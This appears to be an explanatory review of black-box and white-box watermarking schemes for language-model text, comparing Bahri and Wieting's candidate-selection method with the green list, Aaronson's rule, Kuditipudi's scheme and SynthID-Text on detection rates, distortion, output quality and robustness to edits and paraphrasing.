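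Bahri and Wieting write that the sum outperforms Fisher's method. Their results support this when there are few candidates or the blocks are long. The sum's AUC is 90.2% against 86.3% at k = 1 and m = 2, and 94.2% against 92.0% at k = 50 and m = 32. But at k = 1, Fisher's method is slightly better from 16 candidates upwards. With 1,024 candidates, its AUC is 98.5%, against 97.7% for the sum, and it detects about 86% of marked texts, against 80%, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. This is probably because a token chosen over many different alternatives tends to have a number very close to 1. The sum is generally the better choice for API customers, while Fisher's method is better for engineers with white-box access, who can draw 1,024 candidates with little compute.

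The likelihood-ratio test can also use uniform numbers, but then the firm must estimate how they are distributed in marked text. Bahri and Wieting do this by simulation. They fill a grid of m rows and k columns with random numbers, find the row with the largest sum and record its first number. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded numbers approximate the distribution in marked text, assuming that no candidates or n-grams repeat.

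With 32 candidates of 50 tokens, where this assumption is fairly realistic, the test reaches an AUC of 95.5%, slightly better than the sum's 94.2%. At k = 1 it performs poorly, and its AUC falls from 78.1% with two candidates to 55.4% with 1,024. With 1,024 candidates, the simulation treats every winner as the best of 1,024 different tokens, whose number would average 0.999. But many tokens win because the model almost always chooses them, so their numbers can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The test wrongly counts these numbers as evidence against the watermark.

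The choice of random numbers also makes a small difference. Bahri and Wieting favour uniform numbers, partly because they seem to make the watermark more robust to edits. On unedited text, normally distributed numbers did slightly better, with an AUC of 98.5% instead of 97.7% at k = 1 and m = 1,024, and 94.5% instead of 94.2% at k = 50 and m = 32. They are also easier to handle in long texts, because their sum is itself normally distributed, while the sum of uniform numbers follows the Irwin–Hall distribution, which takes much more work to compute.

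In the recursive scheme, Fisher's method also combines the results for several keys. The detector calculates a p-value for each key, multiplies the sum of their natural logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per key. If a firm's key gives a p-value of 0.04 and its client's key gives 0.03, the result is 13.5 and the combined p-value is about 0.009. The firm and its client can do this by sharing only the p-values, without showing each other their keys. The stated false positive rate still holds if the keys are independent.

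Spreading the same number of candidates over several keys weakens detection. With 32 candidates, the recursive scheme's AUC at k = 1 is 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for the flat scheme. At k = 50, it is 83.3%, compared with 94.2%. A firm that controls all the keys will therefore detect more of its texts if it uses just one.

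## How it compares with the green list, SynthID-Text and other schemes

Bahri and Wieting test their watermark against three white-box schemes: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list, Aaronson's rule, and a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. They discuss SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic now use, but do not test it.

### The green list

At every step, the green-list scheme hashes the preceding tokens with a secret key and uses the hash to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed amount, delta, to the logit of every green token, then samples the next token as usual. This multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^delta, which is 2.7 for a delta of 1 and 7.4 for a delta of 2.

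The green list scheme is not distortion-free. For the model that continues "She adopted a" with "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, a delta of 2 raises "dog" to 76% when only "dog" is green, and "cat" to 95% when only "cat" is green. The probabilities don't change when both words have the same colour. When a quarter of the vocabulary is green, "cat" comes out about 66% of the time, averaged over keys, rather than 70%.

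The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens with G green ones gets the score

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The green list's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25), an unmarked 100-token text should contain about 25 green tokens. If a text of that length contains 40, z is 3.5, and fewer than one unmarked text in 1,000 would score that high.

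### Detection at similar perplexity

A larger delta makes the mark easier to detect but distorts the text more, so schemes can be compared fairly only at settings that distort the text about equally. Bahri and Wieting use perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, as a rough measure of distortion. Ordinary sampling gives a perplexity of 3.50 for Mistral and 1.63 for Gemma.

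The table pairs settings with similar perplexity from their results. It shows AUC, with pAUC in brackets.

| Model | Perplexity | Green list | Bahri and Wieting's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | about 3.4 | delta = 1: 86.9% (60.6%) | k = 1, m = 4: 95.8% (82.9%) |
| Mistral | about 3.7 | delta = 2: 97.0% (83.3%) | k = 50, m = 32: 94.2% (71.6%) |
| Gemma | about 1.65 | delta = 0.5: 61.6% (50.7%) | k = 50, m = 16: 89.7% (60.4%) |
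| Gemma | about 1.66 | delta = 1: 72.1% (52.3%) | k = 10, m = 16: 94.7% (75.0%) |

On Mistral, the black-box scheme is clearly better than the green list with one-token blocks, but blocks that short are impractical for API customers. With 50-token blocks, the green list is better. Assuming pAUC was rescaled in the standard way, the green list catches about 67% of marked texts and the black-box scheme about 43%, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%.

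On Gemma, the black-box scheme does far better than the green list, even with long blocks. The green list needs a delta of 3 to reach an AUC of 95.3%, which raises the perplexity to 2.16. So a customer without access to the logits can sometimes get a better watermark than an engineer who has access and uses a green list.

### Aaronson's rule and a fixed list of seeds

Aaronson's original detection score is a sum that grows with the length of the text, so a single threshold for all lengths works badly. Bahri and Wieting convert the score to a p-value, which raises its AUC on Mistral from 71.7% to 97.9%. Their own scheme, with k = 1 and 1,024 candidates, reaches 97.7%.

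Neither Bahri and Wieting's scheme nor Aaronson's rule is clearly easier to detect. Bahri and Wieting's has the higher pAUC, 90.0% against 83.6%, when the unmarked texts are Mistral's most likely replies. Aaronson's has the higher pAUC, 92.9% against 90.5%, when they are normally sampled replies.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a secret list of seeds (256 in this experiment) instead of hashing n-grams. Their software starts at a random position in the list and applies Aaronson's rule with the next seed at each step. The detector isn't given the starting position, so it looks for the best alignment between the text and the list, allowing for inserted and deleted tokens. It then checks how much better this alignment is than those for random lists.

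Detection with this scheme takes much more computation than adding up numbers. Bahri and Wieting speed it up by comparing each text with 5,000 precomputed reference values, but this prevents the p-value from falling below about 0.0002. The scheme's AUC was 87.8% on Mistral and only 58.4% on Gemma.

### Distortion and diversity

Bahri and Wieting say that their scheme detects better than the green list "when matched on perplexity", but the perplexities in their Mistral example differ. Their scheme, with k = 1 and m = 1,024, has a perplexity of 2.61 and an AUC of 97.7%, while the green list, with a delta of 0.5, has a perplexity of 3.39 and an AUC of 73.2%.

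Bahri and Wieting also count their scheme's perplexity of 2.61 as an advantage over Aaronson's 2.81 and Kuditipudi and colleagues' 3.55. But they explain elsewhere that the goal is to keep perplexity close to that of ordinary sampling, which is 3.50, not to minimise it. By that criterion, Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme does best, and Bahri and Wieting's lower figure is a sign of distortion.

The reuse of n-grams under a fixed key is a more likely cause of the low perplexity than the one Bahri and Wieting give. With 1,024 candidates, the key nearly determines which token follows any given three, so a reply that returns to an earlier phrase tends to continue it the same way. The model assigns high probability to such repetition, which lowers the perplexity. Bahri and Wieting instead attribute the low perplexity to a reduction in sampling noise when there are many candidates, but that is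 hard to reconcile with their theorem that replies have the same distribution for any number of candidates.

The perplexity also seems to depend on the key. At k = 1, uniform, normal and chi-squared random numbers all give the same selection rule, because the software converts them to the same scale. Switching between them should therefore have the same effect as switching keys. With 1,024 candidates, the perplexity was 2.61 for uniform numbers, 2.70 for normal and 3.03 for chi-squared. Aaronson's 2.81 lies within that range, so the 0.20 difference from his rule is probably not meaningful. The paper's standard errors don't include this variation, because Bahri and Wieting kept the keys fixed between runs.

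Ten-token blocks instead raise perplexity on Mistral, to between 3.80 and 4.10. Perplexity is highest with two candidates, when the key has the least influence, so the increase probably comes from how the software generated text in blocks. On Gemma, perplexity rises only from 1.63 to about 1.65.

To measure quality, Bahri and Wieting had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare each scheme's replies with the model's most likely reply. They then had Gemini pick the best of three replies from each scheme and repeated the comparison with that one. If a scheme gives varied replies, the best of three should win more often than a single reply.

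| Scheme (Mistral) | Win rate, one reply | Win rate, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 65.3% |
| k = 1, m = 4 | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| k = 1, m = 1,024 | 47.7% | 62.2% |
| k = 10, m = 32 | 43.0% | 60.8% |
| k = 50, m = 32 | 47.3% | 63.9% |
| Aaronson | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 50.3% | 67.3% |
| Green list, delta = 2 | 47.9% | 64.1% |
| Green list, delta = 4 | 26.0% | 41.2% |

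Aaronson's rule gains nothing from three attempts because all three replies are identical. Bahri and Wieting's scheme gains almost as much as ordinary sampling, even with 1,024 candidates. With 5,233 prompts, differences of a point or two could be chance, but the low win rate for ten-token blocks (k = 10) is harder to explain that way. API customers therefore have reason to check the quality of their own output before choosing k = 10 for its better detection.

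The same results weaken Bahri and Wieting's conclusion that the flat scheme beats the recursive one "across metrics and settings". The flat scheme does detect better, but with 512 candidates and k = 1, the recursive scheme's AUC is only half a point lower (97.2% against 97.7%). In the same setting, the recursive scheme's perplexity is much closer to that of ordinary sampling (3.05 against 2.63), and its best-of-three win rate is two points higher.

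### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which picks each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them at random. A secret function gives each token a score of 0 or 1, depending on the key and the previous four tokens. The higher-scoring token in each pair wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again in the next layer, which uses a new function, and this repeats until one token is left.

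Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers. Running the full tournament would take more than a billion draws per token, but software with access to the probabilities can calculate each layer's effect directly. If the tokens that score 1 have a total probability of q, the layer multiplies their probabilities by 2 − q and all others by 1 − q. In the cat and dog example, the probability of "dog" rises from 30% to 51% if only "dog" scores 1, and falls to 9% if only "cat" does. These two cases are equally likely and the probability of "dog" averages 30% across them, so the layer is distortion-free.

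On Gemma-7B, the 30 layers increased the time per token by only 0.57%, whereas a black-box customer pays for every candidate.

Even where Bahri and Wieting's recursive scheme overlaps with SynthID-Text, at k = 1 with two candidates per key, the settings and the detector differ:

- Bahri and Wieting use at most nine keys in their experiments, against SynthID-Text's 30 layers.
- They use uniform random numbers, which practically never tie, instead of 0 or 1.
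- They combine the keys' p-values with equal weight, while Dathathri and colleagues average the scores, with or without weights, or train a Bayesian detector on marked and unmarked texts.

Each layer uses up some entropy and leaves less for the next, so it helps to weight the layers differently. Fernandez and colleagues explain that SynthID-Text's weighted score counts later layers less for this reason. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that later layers are weaker in all existing distortion-free watermarks that stack layers, so Bahri and Wieting's equal weights probably lose some evidence.

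The Bayesian detector performed better than the simpler scores in Dathathri and colleagues' tests, but it has to be trained on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score instead, on the grounds that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

When more than two candidates compete under one key, SynthID-Text distorts the text because it doesn't fully correct for candidates that came up more than once. Bahri and Wieting's exponent makes that correction for any number of candidates.

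Unlike Bahri and Wieting's algorithm, SynthID-Text keeps a history of each reply. If the previous four tokens have already occurred together in the reply, it samples the next token without the watermark, which helps to prevent loops. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant change in perplexity.

Neither paper compares Bahri and Wieting's scheme with SynthID-Text experimentally, and no later direct comparison was found. SynthID-Text is probably the better choice for engineers with white-box access, though the evidence is indirect. Dathathri and colleagues found it easier to detect than an Aaronson-type rule, especially at low entropy, and Bahri and Wieting's scheme performs about as well as Aaronson's at k = 1 with many candidates. But the two teams used different sampling settings, unmarked texts and detectors, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

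Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. Before Google adopted it, Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from live use. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude's watermark is also a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026). Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act. By early December, the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed the watermark for all current Claude models, including when customers use them through the API, AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. With six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

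### Adding a second key to marked text

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message that could identify a customer, so a firm still has a reason to have its own key despite these deployments.

But a firm that builds on Claude now draws its candidates from a model that already watermarks its output, so it has fewer distinct candidates to choose from. Without that watermark, two draws in the cat and dog example differ 42% of the time. With 30 layers of SynthID-Text, they differ at most about 10% of the time, averaged over the provider's keys. If the firm picks one token at a time, its candidates will usually be identical.

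Longer blocks help, because two candidates that each contain 20 such choices could differ at some point up to 88% of the time. Once they differ, the provider's hash gets different input, so their continuations diverge. But they still share the n-grams before that point, and longer blocks mean fewer selections per text. The firm would probably need longer texts or more candidates to get the detection rates that Bahri and Wieting report for unmarked models.

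Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, identify the same problem in applications that request several responses to one prompt. Deployed distortion-free watermarks avoid reusing a context within a response but not across responses, so responses that begin with the same template get the same watermark choices there. Guo and colleagues propose a watermark that makes the responses independent again by keeping one history for the whole request, but the provider would have to adopt it.

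The firm's selection should not remove the provider's mark, because every candidate carries it. As with nested keys, each single output still follows the model's original distribution when averaged over both keys.

We found no measurement of a second key added to SynthID-Text. The closest evidence is from Bahri and Wieting's recursive scheme at k = 1, where one key with two candidates gives an AUC of 90.2% and two nested keys with two candidates each give 93.4%. The second key therefore improves detection when added to one weak layer, but these results don't show how much it would help after 30 layers, or how well a firm could detect its own key alone. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), a study of image watermarks, cites earlier work in which putting several watermarks in one text made detection less accurate.

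### Edited and paraphrased text

Bahri and Wieting also tested how well each mark survives changes to the text. They replaced a random 10% of the tokens and, separately, had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase the replies. The table shows AUC on Mistral. The paraphrasing figures cover only texts of 150 to 250 tokens, because detection was essentially no better than chance on shorter ones.

| Scheme | Unedited | 10% replaced | Paraphrased |
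|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, m = 1,024 | 97.7% | 94.0% | 52.8% |
| k = 10, m = 32 | 98.2% | 94.0% | 55.0% |
| k = 50, m = 32 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 51.1% |
| Aaronson, corrected for length | 97.9% | 94.8% | 58.8% |
| Green list, delta = 2 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| Green list, delta = 4 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 87.8% | 87.2% | 75.9% |

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about two-thirds of the four-token n-grams intact. With 50-token blocks, the share of marked texts the detector catches falls from about 43% to 17%, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. Detection with Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme barely declines, because each replacement affects only one position in the alignment.

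Paraphrasing reduces detection of Bahri and Wieting's watermark almost to chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme has the best AUC after paraphrasing, but it detects only about 7% of marked texts at low false positive rates.

### Combining watermarks with a classifier

In their 2025 study, Bahri and Wieting also tested the other watermarks on 100-token Gemma replies and human answers. Their own scheme classified 89.9% of the texts correctly, close to 90.4% for Aaronson's rule and 90.2% for the green list at a delta of 3. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme reached only 61.0%. However, the green list at a delta of 3 raised Gemma's perplexity by a third in the earlier experiment.

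Binoculars, a detector that uses two other language models and no watermark, did better than any of the watermarks, with about 93%.

The choice of watermark made little difference once Bahri and Wieting added the RoBERTa classifier. The combination reached 98.6% with their own scheme, 98.3% with Aaronson's rule, 98.2% with the green list at a delta of 3, and 96.0% with Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme. The classifier helps most where the watermark is weakest. In one comparison, adding it raised accuracy from 75% to over 95% on the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy.

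Paraphrasing again made the watermarks nearly useless, while detectors that don't rely on a watermark still classified about 70 to 80% of the texts correctly.
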